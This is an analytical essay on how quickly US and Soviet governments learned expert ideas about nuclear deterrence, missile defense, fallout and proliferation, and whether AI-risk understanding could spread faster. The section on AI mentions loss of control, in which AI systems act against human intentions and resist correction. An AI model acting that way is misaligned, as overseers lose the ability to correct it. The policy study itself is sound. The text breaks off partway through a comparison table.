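# How quickly governments learned about nuclear danger, and whether they could learn about AI risk faster

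## What governments had to understand about nuclear weapons, and now about AI

In the quarter-century after 1945, officials in Washington and Moscow gradually adopted ideas about nuclear weapons that civilian experts had already worked out. Some of these ideas contradicted ordinary military sense. The hardest to accept was probably the claim that building defenses against missiles can make nuclear war more likely. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty whose preamble reflects that claim, though scholars still disagree about how far the leaders who signed it believed it. Similar questions now arise over artificial intelligence (AI), as researchers warn governments of dangers that few officials are trained to judge.

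### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing would-be attackers that they would lose more than they gained. Nuclear deterrence does this by threatening retaliation. In the 1950s many well-informed people thought this worked more or less by itself. They reasoned that each side had enough bombs to ruin the other, so neither would start a war.

Albert Wohlstetter attacked that belief in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the US Air Force. He criticized, among others, the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that aggression would be folly for the Russians even if they had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would deter an attack only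 if they could reach their targets. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate points, in shelters strong enough to survive at the edge of a bomb crater, he put each bomber's chance of surviving the attack on it at about one in a million.

Most later nuclear thinking therefore depends on the distinction between a first strike and a second strike. A first strike is an attack by the side that uses nuclear weapons first, especially one on the other side's nuclear forces. A second strike is the victim's retaliation. A country can deter an attack only if it could still retaliate after absorbing one, and the number of bombs it has before the war reveals little about whether it could. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the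 air defenses and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation.

President Kennedy adopted the same standard in his 1961 budget message, which a 1964 U.S. Naval Institute article ranked among the most authoritative statements of American deterrence policy. He wanted any aggressor to know that enough retaliatory forces would "survive a first strike" and penetrate its defenses.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling compared the problem to a gunfight. Either man could kill the other with a revolver, but it was not certain that both would die, so each had a reason to shoot first. If both could be sure of living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by shooting first. By this reasoning, Schelling wrote, 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of survival.

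### Why a vulnerable force invites attack

Suppose two rivals each have 100 single-warhead missiles in underground silos, and each warhead has an even chance of destroying the silo it is fired at. A side that launches all its missiles would destroy about 50 of its rival's, leaving itself with none and its rival with 50, so attacking is plainly a bad idea.

If each side has 100 missiles with ten warheads each, an attacker can fire 40 missiles and send four warheads to each enemy silo. If each warhead has a one-in-two chance of destroying its silo, a silo survives all four with probability (1/2)⁴, or one in sixteen. About six of the victim's missiles survive, and the attacker still has 60. Both sides can do this calculation and know that the other can too, so in a crisis, a government that expects war may decide that waiting is riskier than attacking first.

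The United States first tested such missiles, known as multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, in the late 1960s. Matthew Bunn and Kosta Tsipis analyzed actual Soviet and American forces in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (1983). On the usual assumptions, one of the more accurate Soviet warheads had a 63 percent chance of destroying an American silo, and two had an 86 percent chance. Two thousand warheads could therefore destroy nearly nine-tenths of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force. But those figures assume that every weapon works, and at a more plausible reliability of 75 percent, the two-warhead figure falls to 72 percent. After allowing for shared aiming errors and for explosions that destroy later warheads, Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not confidently expect to destroy much more than half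 of the missiles. Land-based missiles were also only a quarter of American strategic forces; submarines and bombers made up the rest.

So the simple sum exaggerates the temptation, though its direction is right. Fear also contributes to the temptation. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examines whether two rational players could drive up a small initial chance of attack merely because each fears what the other fears.

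### Strategic stability

Nuclear strategists wanted strategic stability, which usually means that neither side gains by striking first (crisis stability) or by building more weapons (arms race stability). James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013) that these are one phenomenon on two timescales. A state that fears for its forces can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within days, or build more over several years. In October 1969, during a border crisis with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defense minister Lin Biao ordered a nuclear alert, fearing an imminent Soviet attack. In August 1978, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast.

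Acton calls a deterrence relationship stable if neither party has, or believes it has, a reason to change its forces out of worry that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Critics have long found this picture too mechanical. Wohlstetter himself, writing with Stephen Prowse in 1988, objected that countries do not go to war simply because they mistakenly expect an attack. Acton accepts that the main causes of war are political, but he argues that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, nobody should also feel pressed to fire first. That seems right, but it limits how much the idea can help, because a government can fully understand crisis stability and still blunder into a war over something else.

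Governments have used the term "strategic stability" in different senses. Some officials mean the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, and others mean something close to general harmony. Russian officials, in Acton's account, apply it to almost anything that worries them, while many Chinese scholars doubt that it fits a relationship as unequal as the one between China and the United States. Washington and Moscow first agreed on a use of the term in a joint statement of June 1990, according to PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025). They had signed a treaty built on the idea eighteen years earlier.

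### Arms control and disarmament

Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons. Arms control is broader and covers any cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely or less destructive, even if the number of weapons stays the same or grows. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), an essay first published in 1960, Schelling pointed out that arms control might cost more than the old arms race, and that rivals might sensibly negotiate for more arms, fewer arms or different ones.

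His arithmetic shows why. Take missiles with single warheads and even odds again, and suppose that a country needs 100 survivors to retaliate convincingly. If it starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to push it below that line. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. A treaty with a high ceiling could therefore be safer than one with a low ceiling, because cheating on a small scale would gain nothing. (The result depends on single warheads. With ten to a missile, the attacker's bill shrinks tenfold.)

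The logic of deterrence also reverses some common moral judgments about weapons. A missile submarine that nobody can find is reassuring because its owner has no need to fire in a hurry. An inaccurate weapon that can destroy only cities gives nobody an incentive to strike first, whereas an accurate one that can destroy missile silos does. Schelling compared the resulting balance to the old practice of exchanging hostages, with whole populations in place of princes. Many people found this repellent, so it is understandable that officials took time to absorb it. Schelling expected that spreading an understanding of such arguments would be nearly impossible, even within governments, and that new technology would soon overturn many of the detailed conclusions.

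Enemies could still use the theory because it did not require trust. Both sides lose if a false alarm starts a war, so each has a selfish reason to reduce the advantage of striking first. Schelling thought they might see this more easily if they openly admitted their distrust.

People favor arms agreements for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, separates three aims: disarmament, for those who blame war on military interest groups; stability, for those who blame dangerous kinds of weapons; and advantage, for those who blame aggressive states and want to keep them weaker. It finds all three in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 treaty, so a signature on an arms agreement is weak evidence of what the signer believed.

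### Missile defense and the ABM Treaty

Missile defense, or ABM (anti-ballistic missile) defense, shoots down incoming nuclear missiles. In the American Safeguard system of 1969, as the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* describes it, one radar picked up a warhead thousands of miles from its target and a second then guided the interceptors. Computers had about ten to twenty minutes to tell warheads from decoys, predict their paths and assign interceptors to them. The interceptors also carried nuclear warheads. The long-range Spartan was to explode above the atmosphere, and the very fast, short-range Sprint was to catch any warheads that got through.

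Missile defenses can make a first strike more tempting. In the earlier example of rivals with ten warheads on each missile, the victim of a first strike has about six missiles left, or some 60 warheads. A defense that would be hopeless against the original 1,000 might stop many of those 60, and a leader who believes this has one more reason to strike first. Even without a crisis, the other side will probably add warheads to be sure of getting through, and warheads cost less than the defenses needed to stop them. The National Academies trace the American decision to develop MIRVs in large part to the Soviet defenses around Moscow. American scientists pressed the case against missile defenses on their own government and on Soviet colleagues well before formal negotiations began.

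The argument is strongest against defending cities. Interceptors around missile silos protect the ability to retaliate, which stability requires. Silos are also easier to defend, because only some of the missiles need to survive.

After two and a half years of talks, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty (1972) in Moscow on May 26, 1972. Its preamble states that limits on missile defense would help to curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war. The main terms were these:

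- Neither side could defend its whole territory, or lay the base for such a defense.
- Each could have two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each.
- Neither could develop, test or deploy defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles.
- Each would check on the other with its own satellites and similar means, and neither would interfere with them. A joint commission would handle doubts about compliance.
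- The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardized its "supreme interests."

A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Governments can also drop an idea they have adopted. The United States left the treaty on June 13, 2002, six months after President George W. Bush announced the withdrawal, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

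### What officials are asked to grasp about AI

Scholars of international politics use two terms to describe how expert ideas of this kind spread. Haas (1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals who share values and beliefs about causes and effects, and who have a recognized claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Track II talks are unofficial meetings between experts from rival countries, and Track 1.5 talks also include some serving officials. NTI's *Risky Business* cites a Chinese-American dialogue on nuclear weapons that ran from 2004 to 2019 as an example of Track 1.5 talks.

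The ideas governments now have to understand concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, these models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Methods for controlling them are still imperfect.

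Researchers ask officials to understand roughly three dangers. The first is misuse, for example by people who want help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which countries at a 2023 summit in Britain mandated, draws on more than 100 experts to assess such risks. The report also covers the second danger, loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, calls this risk "hypothesized" in its summary of the report.

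The remaining danger is a race in which each company or government takes risks because it fears that a rival will succeed first. Schelling's gunfighters were in a similar position. Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, argues in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that commercial money and security fears in both East and West have given the initiative to the least cautious developers. A nuclear strategist could count silos and warheads, but nobody has a comparable calculation for loss of control of AI. Gardels reports a joint statement in which Chinese and Western scientists, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, said that the science needed to control very advanced systems does not yet exist. Officials may reasonably find their warning harder to check than Wohlstetter's.

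How long did governments take to learn what nuclear experts already knew, and what sped up their learning? Could AI researchers who talk across borders bring rival governments to a common understanding of AI's dangers faster?

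## How to tell real learning from tactical adaptation

The motives of the Soviet leaders who signed an arms treaty in 1972 are still in dispute, because signing a treaty reveals little about what the signer believes. Measuring how long governments took to learn about nuclear danger therefore requires a definition of learning and some idea of what evidence would show it.

### What counts as learning

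According to Levy's *Learning and foreign policy* (1994), people learn when interpreting something they have experienced or observed leads them to change a belief, become more or less confident in it, or acquire a new idea, skill or way of working. Bar-Siman-Tov adopts this definition for the study of war and peace in *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution*. Under this definition, people can learn without changing what they do, as when an official learns that the existing policy was right.

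Levy also distinguishes causal from diagnostic learning. In causal learning, people revise their beliefs about cause and effect, such as whether missile defenses provoke a rival into building more missiles. In diagnostic learning, they revise their view of the situation, such as what the rival wants or how strong it is. A government that makes concessions because its rival seems friendlier will probably withdraw them when the rival seems less friendly. A new belief about the effects of missile defense might last longer.

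Government learning is narrower than learning in Levy's sense. It is a change in what officials believe, caused by experience or evidence, that alters what the government does. In tactical adaptation, the government changes its policy under pressure or for some reward, while its officials go on believing what they believed before. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, describes a likely example. The Reagan administration meant to delay arms talks until it had modernized its nuclear forces, but the nuclear freeze movement, a mass campaign to halt the arms race, pushed it into talks sooner. Officials could agree to that without believing anything new about nuclear weapons. (Knopf also mentions some evidence that the movement drew out an anti-nuclear streak in Reagan himself, so even here the line blurs.)

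Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, distinguishes simple learning, in which officials find new means to an unchanged goal, from complex learning, in which they change the goal itself or their understanding of the problem behind it. *Learning in Political Analysis* (2023) reports that scholars of domestic policy draw a similar line between learning about particular policy instruments and learning new values or beliefs about how to make policy. Levy suspects that Americans learned more from the Vietnam War about how to fight and keep the public's support than about when to intervene.

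Suppose three governments cancel their missile defense systems for different reasons. The first has run short of money and would resume building if it could, which is tactical adaptation. The second still wants to protect its cities but has concluded that interceptors cost more than the warheads needed to overwhelm them, so it digs shelters instead. This is simple learning. The third shows complex learning because it no longer wants to protect its cities, having concluded that doing so would frighten its rival into building more missiles or firing first.

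Some scholars draw the boundary elsewhere. For Ernst Haas (a different person from the Haas who defined epistemic communities), a government that tries new means, or even new ends, is still only adapting as long as it keeps its old beliefs about cause and effect. Much of what Nye calls simple learning would be adaptation in those terms. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found five usages of "learning" in studies of American and Soviet foreign policy:

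- In the neorealist usage, states learn when they respond to changes in the balance of power and in the rewards and penalties that come with it.
- In the belief-system usage, policymakers learn when the content of their beliefs changes.
- In the cognitive-structural usage, their thinking has to become more complex. They draw finer distinctions, live with conflicting considerations, connect their ideas and reflect on their own reasoning.
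- In the organizational and cultural usage, institutions learn when they change their procedures or shared assumptions.
- In the efficiency usage, learning means matching means to ends better than before.

The neorealist usage does not separate learning from adaptation, because it counts a government that merely gives in to a stronger rival as having learned. Under the efficiency usage, saying that a government learned is a form of praise. The definition of government learning given above is closest to the belief-system usage, but it also requires policy to change.

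Knopf, who studies nuclear policy at the Middlebury Institute, reduces the disagreement over the word "learning" to three choices. A writer can use it neutrally or approvingly, can apply it to means or to ends, and can say that only individuals learn or that collectives do too. He thinks the right choices depend on the purpose. Neutral use works best for measuring how fast governments took up expert ideas, because it leaves open whether the experts were right. Knopf also separates factual learning, about what nuclear weapons physically do, from inferential learning, about which policies follow. Leaders who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether to abolish the weapons, keep forces stable, or seek superiority. He argues that peace is more likely when rival leaders come to share certain inferences, a process known as shared learning.

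### How one official's belief becomes policy

Bar-Siman-Tov summarizes four stages that Levy describes. First, experience changes what decision-makers believe. They then consider a new policy because they see that their objectives require one. Next, they have to overcome obstacles and build agreement to adopt it. Finally, they need institutions and political allies to carry it through.

Any of these stages can fail. *Political learning by doing* (Stein 1994) reviews psychological experiments in which contradictory information often strengthened people's beliefs, because they reasoned the contradiction away. Bad news may also fail to reach leaders. Lloyd Etheredge studied the aftermath of the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. He thought the US government had learned little from the invasion, partly because subordinates who told the truth put themselves at risk.

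Leaders can also learn but be unable to act on what they learned. According to research that Levy cites, Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union from 1982 to 1984, had concluded that Soviet troops must leave Afghanistan but that withdrawal was politically impossible. The troops stayed until 1989. Levy also points out that when experts disagree, leaders can pick the ones whose ideas justify what they already wanted. He thinks writers on epistemic communities often underrate this.

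A government can change course without anyone changing their mind. Levy describes a model by the political scientist Andrew Farkas of how small groups choose foreign policies, in which members gain influence when events favor the policies they preferred. If a failed policy discredits one faction and brings another to power, it seems fair to say the government has learned from experience, although no individual has. It is harder to call the change learning if the old leader merely died.

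### Five tests

Tetlock warned that many claims about learning depend on inferring what officials thought from what they said. Five tests can make this inference more reliable, though each can mislead.

1. *Private records match public words.* Officials who have changed their minds should argue from the new belief in memos, minutes and diaries that they did not expect outsiders to read. For recent decisions these papers are usually secret. Even when archives open, they need care, because people write memos to win arguments, and an ambitious subordinate will echo the boss in private too.

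2. *The policy outlasts the incentive.* If a government stopped building a weapon because money was short, it should start again when money returns. If it doesn't, belief may be the reason. So may inertia, since careers and budgets grow up around any policy. A reversal can mislead as well. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 says little about what officials believed in 1972, because different people were in charge.

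3. *The reasoning spreads to new cases.* Someone who understands why vulnerable missiles invite attack should also worry, unprompted, about vulnerable bombers and command posts. An official who is only adapting will tend to confine the change to the place where the pressure is. But slogans spread too, and people may carry a sincere belief into cases that it doesn't fit.

4. *The government accepts a cost.* It gives up something that it would have kept on its old beliefs, such as a weapon or the goodwill of its generals. One has to compare the sacrifice with what the government could otherwise have had. Scrapping a system that never worked costs little, and a concession may simply be payment for something else. Some new beliefs are also cheap to act on, so a low cost doesn't rule out learning.

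5. *The change does not simply track a shift in power.* If policy turns whenever the military or economic balance does, beliefs may add nothing to the explanation. It helps to find factions or governments that faced the same shift and responded differently. This test is hard on good learners. Levy notes that people who revised their beliefs strictly according to the evidence would follow events so closely that their beliefs had no independent effect. Losing ground is also evidence in its own right that a policy has failed.

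Private records and the spread of reasoning are the most direct evidence of what officials thought. The other tests mainly help rule out other explanations, so a government doesn't have to pass all five.

### Gorbachev after 1985

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. Over the next six years his government agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan and let the communist regimes of Eastern Europe fall. Gorbachev called his approach "new thinking." The case is hard to classify because the Soviet economy was also failing, and either a change of mind or a shortage of money could explain much of what he did.

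Stein, who interviewed Gorbachev in 1993, argues that Gorbachev learned by trial and error. He had few fixed views on security and was open to experts, and his commitment to reform at home gave him a strong motive to look for a better approach. He tried things, quickly saw the results, and revised his understanding of the problem. Stein doubts that Soviet decline alone can explain the direction he took. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet nuclear forces were modernizing extensively and could grow further, and it expected economic and political factors to do little to restrain them.

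Brooks and Wohlforth's *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* gives material pressure much more weight. It argues that Soviet decline was steeper and began earlier than scholars had assumed, and that isolation from increasingly global production was becoming very costly. Gorbachev's three predecessors had each tried to hold down defense spending, and Gorbachev turned to radical cutbacks abroad only after his milder economic reforms had failed.

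English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, replied that the new thinkers acted from ideals and that Gorbachev had intended radical change all along. English accepted that economic decline was necessary for the reforms but denied that it was sufficient. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, answered that they had never claimed it was sufficient, only that cutting back was the most likely response to decline.

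Brooks and Wohlforth's best evidence concerns Gorbachev's opponents. If ideas made the difference, officials with different ideas should have had a different plan, but they found no overall alternative. English offered one from General Makhmut Gareev, a senior officer on the General Staff. In an interview, Gareev said he had wanted to drop Soviet clients in the third world, keep out of a costly war in Afghanistan and stop matching the American arsenal weapon for weapon. He also favored smaller armed forces and fewer troops in Eastern Europe. Brooks and Wohlforth reasonably call this a hard-liner's version of the same retreat. Gareev also wanted a crash program in military technology, but by Gorbachev's account the military already took 80 percent of Soviet spending on science.

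Gorbachev does fairly well on the five tests, though some results are hard to interpret. A study of his speeches classed him as a traditionalist until March 1985 and an ardent reformer afterwards. Stein points out that nobody rising through the Soviet system could speak freely, so the early speeches are poor evidence of what he believed, and the sudden change is weak evidence of opportunism. Andropov's adviser Georgi Arbatov told Stein that Andropov's review of the Afghan war never touched the fundamentals of Soviet security. Gorbachev's rethinking certainly went further, extending to missiles and eventually to Eastern Europe. But a wish to save money could also explain that breadth, since all these commitments were expensive.

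He also accepted real losses, including the Oka missile, which hard-liners had fought to keep out of the 1987 treaty. We can't know whether his policy would have outlasted the economic pressure, because that pressure kept growing until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. His boldest moves did come after 1987, as the economy worsened.

Stein and her critics are partly explaining different stages. Stein explains how Gorbachev came to a new belief. Brooks and Wohlforth write that they cared less about where the new ideas came from than about how they became "saleable" to skeptics, and English agrees that economic necessity was Gorbachev's best argument with the old guard. Gorbachev probably did learn, and in the complex sense, since he came to treat security as something rivals had to arrange together. Without the economic crisis, he might have ended up like Andropov, unable to act on his conclusions.

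### Do beliefs merely follow interests?

A skeptic might generalize from this case that officials always believe whatever suits their country or career, and only call it learning. Levy's point about leaders choosing convenient experts supports this suspicion, as do some of the hard-liners who backed Gorbachev. English suspected that Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defense minister, had backed him for the sake of his career. Brooks and Wohlforth suggest checking what such people thought before their appointment, what analysis they commissioned afterwards, and how they persuaded others. Yazov had ordered a study of Russian military reforms going back to the sixteenth century, and was impressed by the link it showed between the size of an army and the strength of the economy. He seems to have acted more from conviction than careerism, though his conviction was about economics.

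But the objection generally fails, because people with the same interests often hold opposite beliefs. Nye cites two Soviet officers who disagreed in 1965, though they served the same state against the same enemy. General Talensky wrote that it was a dangerous illusion to think thermonuclear war could still serve political ends, while Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory in advance would morally disarm the army.

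A government's interests are also not enough to determine its policy. Every government wants to avoid a nuclear attack, but whether it should build missile defenses depends on how it thinks its rival will respond. To decide, officials need a belief about cause and effect, which someone has to supply.

### Learning the wrong lesson

Governments often learn things that aren't true. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and within a year they were at war with him anyway. Later leaders concluded that concessions to an aggressor invite more aggression. According to Levy, Truman invoked this lesson over Korea, Eden over Suez, Kennedy over Cuba, Johnson over Vietnam and the elder George Bush over the Persian Gulf. Judged by how widely its reasoning spread, Munich is one of the most successful lessons on record. Lebow and Zhang (2024), in *History, Learning,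 and International Relations*, object that the lesson reduces every case to appeasement or resistance, when a government might do best by combining them.

They argue that lessons catch on for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, and that simple lessons and those that call for action do better. General Matthew Ridgway drew a lesson of restraint from the Korean War. He argued against intervening in Vietnam because he thought the United States should avoid another land war in Asia, but Johnson intervened. Reiter (1994), in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, proposes that governments tend to draw lessons only from events on the scale of a great war or depression. If so, they were badly placed to learn about war between two nuclear-armed rivals, because nobody had experienced one and waiting for one was too dangerous.

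Accurate history does not guarantee good decisions either. The French built the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications on their eastern border, because they had correctly observed that defenders held the advantage on the Western Front in the First World War. By 1940 tanks and aircraft had changed that. Inaccurate history, on the other hand, may have helped Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis. He had been reading Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, which may have made him more cautious, though Lebow and Zhang think it wrongly blamed the First World War on leaders who did not know their own military plans.

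It is also hard to know whether leaders mean what they say about the past. Jack Snyder, a scholar of imperial expansion, thinks Truman used the lesson of Munich to sell his policies, while Levy thinks Truman believed it. If Levy is right, Truman really did learn, whether or not the lesson was correct. A sincere belief like this can stop leaders from accepting later evidence, which is why Lebow and Zhang write that learning "can be a serious impediment to learning." A government could pass all five tests and still be mistaken, so we need separate evidence to judge whether what it learned is true.

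## How long officials took to absorb nuclear ideas

Whether or not an idea is right, its learning lag runs from experts' first clear statement of it to a government's adoption of it. Between two rivals there are really four lags, all starting from that same statement:

- to the experts' own government, when it acts on the idea;
- to the rival's experts, when they accept it;
- to the rival's leaders, when they act on it;
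- to an agreement between the two governments that depends on it.

These intervals overlap, so adding them would count some years twice, and they do not have to end in that order. The agreement is the easiest to assign a date to, but it is the weakest evidence of what officials believed.

### Nye's five issues

In 1987 Nye compared American and Soviet learning on five issues: the destructive power of nuclear weapons, control over them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's deterrent forces. The degree of learning he found differed from issue to issue. His later article *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011) gives many of the dates.

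The American and Soviet governments learned early and separately how destructive nuclear weapons were, from their own tests and calculations. Nikita Khrushchev recalled that when he became Soviet party leader in 1953 and learned the facts, he could not sleep for several days. He slept again once he was convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons." The strategist Bernard Brodie and his colleagues had concluded in a 1946 book that deterring war was the only rational military policy. Leaders on both sides came close to that view within about ten years. But it took until 1985, 39 years after the book, for Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to jointly declare that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

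The United States and the Soviet Union learned similar lessons about controlling nuclear weapons from false alarms and accidents. They set up a hotline in 1963 and made agreements on nuclear accidents and on incidents at sea in the early 1970s. They began to cooperate against proliferation in the mid-1960s. Direct negotiations over the arms race itself did not begin until the third decade of the nuclear age.

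Officials agreed least about force structure. American strategists argued for decades over which weapons deterrence required, and in 1976 a group around the former official Paul Nitze was still warning of American weakness even though the country had tens of thousands of warheads. Nye records one small case of Americans learning from Soviet practice. After seeing the Soviet Union keep rail-mobile missiles in garrison, the US Air Force decided that doing the same might be safe enough.

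This order makes sense because a government can find out what a hydrogen bomb does by exploding one, but to learn whether a new missile is destabilizing, it has to work out how a secretive rival will respond. The order also reflects how hard each agreement was to reach. Nye points out that the earliest treaties dealt with tests that were easy to detect and with weapons that third countries might acquire, so neither superpower had to give up much to the other.

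### Fallout and the test ban

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Within weeks of the test, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

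About a month after the Bravo test, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb program, and several colleagues warned the party leadership in a secret memorandum that around a hundred large hydrogen bombs could make the planet uninhabitable. In 1958 the physicist Andrei Sakharov estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people.

American officials heard conflicting advice. The Atomic Energy Commission published an account of fallout in February 1955 but maintained that testing posed little risk. The chemist Linus Pauling collected the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists who wanted the tests to stop. But the physicist Edward Teller told President Eisenhower in 1957 that further tests would lead to bombs with hardly any fallout.

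On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union said it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same (McDonnell 2023, *Working with the Adversary*). All three paused seven months later, after many hurried tests. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. During that time, negotiators failed to agree on a treaty, partly because they could not settle how to detect cheating and partly because each side wanted to look better than the other in public.

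A treaty aimed only at fallout was on offer more than four years before one was signed. In April 1959 Eisenhower offered to ban only tests in the atmosphere, which cause most of the fallout and are easy to detect. Khrushchev refused, and he turned down similar offers in 1961 and 1962. He changed his mind in July 1963, and on August 5 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

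Khrushchev knew about fallout throughout, so it can't explain why he accepted in 1963 what he had rejected in 1959. In *Back from the Brink*, an honors thesis at Emory University, Weil (2011) weighs several explanations for the shift, including the nuclear balance, domestic politics and the Soviet quarrel with China. Weil concludes that Khrushchev most likely changed his beliefs after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye* (1987), Nye says that both Kennedy and Khrushchev also justified the treaty partly as a way to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

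Both sides also gave up little by signing the treaty, since they could keep testing underground, and did. The nine years from Bravo to the treaty overstate how long leaders took to understand fallout, because they spent much of that time bargaining over other things.

### Locks on warheads

In 1958 Fred Iklé and two colleagues at RAND studied how an accident, or one disturbed or disobedient person, might set off a nuclear weapon. They proposed combination locks, among other safeguards. Engineers later developed these locks into permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from arming a warhead without entering a code held by a higher authority.

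Senior commanders could also disobey. Nye relates that in 1957 General Curtis LeMay of the Strategic Air Command told a civilian investigator, Robert Sprague, that if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. When Sprague protested that this was not national policy, LeMay replied, "It's my policy." A lock on the weapons would have stopped LeMay only if someone else held the code.

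The idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons gained political support in late 1960, when members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe. They found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, some guarded by a single American sentry. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who traveled with them, pressed for locks, and engineers soon had a prototype. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons assigned to NATO.

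The government therefore acted about four years after Iklé's warning and less than two years after the tour. But Kennedy may have worried more about allies than accidents, because the locks also stopped a NATO partner from using American bombs on its own. His order left out much of the arsenal, and the US Navy's submarine missiles had no comparable locks until the 1990s.

American officials wanted the Soviet Union to copy the locks they used to prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech. It is hard to say when the Soviet Union installed similar ones, partly because it had another way to prevent unauthorized use. In the early years it stored many warheads away from their missiles, under separate guard. Soviet leaders could therefore have shared the American worry for years without installing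 locks. In 1971 the two governments agreed to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental and unauthorized use, but each could choose its own.

### Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons

A 1946 report to the US State Department, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write, warned that developing atomic energy for peaceful and military uses involves much of the same work. Both superpowers later acted as if they could keep the two apart, or at least control the countries they helped. From 1953, Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program promoted nuclear technology abroad. Nye argues that the lobby the program created helped provide India with materials for its 1974 nuclear explosion. The Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb in 1957 but broke the promise in 1959 as the two countries quarreled. China tested its own bomb in October 1964.

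At the United Nations in 1958, Ireland proposed an international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. One obstacle was an American plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews, because Moscow feared it would bring West Germany closer to having the bomb. In January 1965 a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary, urged President Johnson to give non-proliferation a much higher priority. Between 1964 and 1966, according to McDonnell, the American and Soviet governments worked out a compromise that preserved existing NATO arrangements and denied West Germany an independent nuclear force. This opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

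The superpowers' interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries does not explain the treaty by itself, because they had the same interest in the 1950s, when they were handing out reactors and, in one case, promising a bomb. By 1968 they seem to have lost confidence that they could control what other countries did with their help. This is compatible with McDonnell's finding that nuclear cooperation between rivals lasts best when neither expects to gain on the other, leaders take a long view, and cheating is hard to hide.

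Some learning about proliferation was much faster. In 1977 Nye was an official in the Carter administration, which wanted France to cancel its sale to Pakistan of a plant for extracting plutonium. Nye says in the *War and Peace* interview that he showed a key French official intelligence that Pakistan was trying to build a bomb, and that the official answered, "If this is true, we'll have to change our position." France withdrew from the deal the following year. Nye credits the information rather than American pressure, though he is not a neutral witness. If he is right, one meeting was enough to start diagnostic learning, in which the French revised their view of what Pakistan was doing without needing a new theory of why proliferation was dangerous.

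### The lags compared

With bomber vulnerability and missile defense added, the approximate lags look like this:

| Idea and starting point | Experts' own government | Rival's experts | Rival's leaders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests should stop because of fallout (Bravo, 1954) | 5 years (1959 offer) | Under 1 year | 9 years at most | 9 years (1963) |
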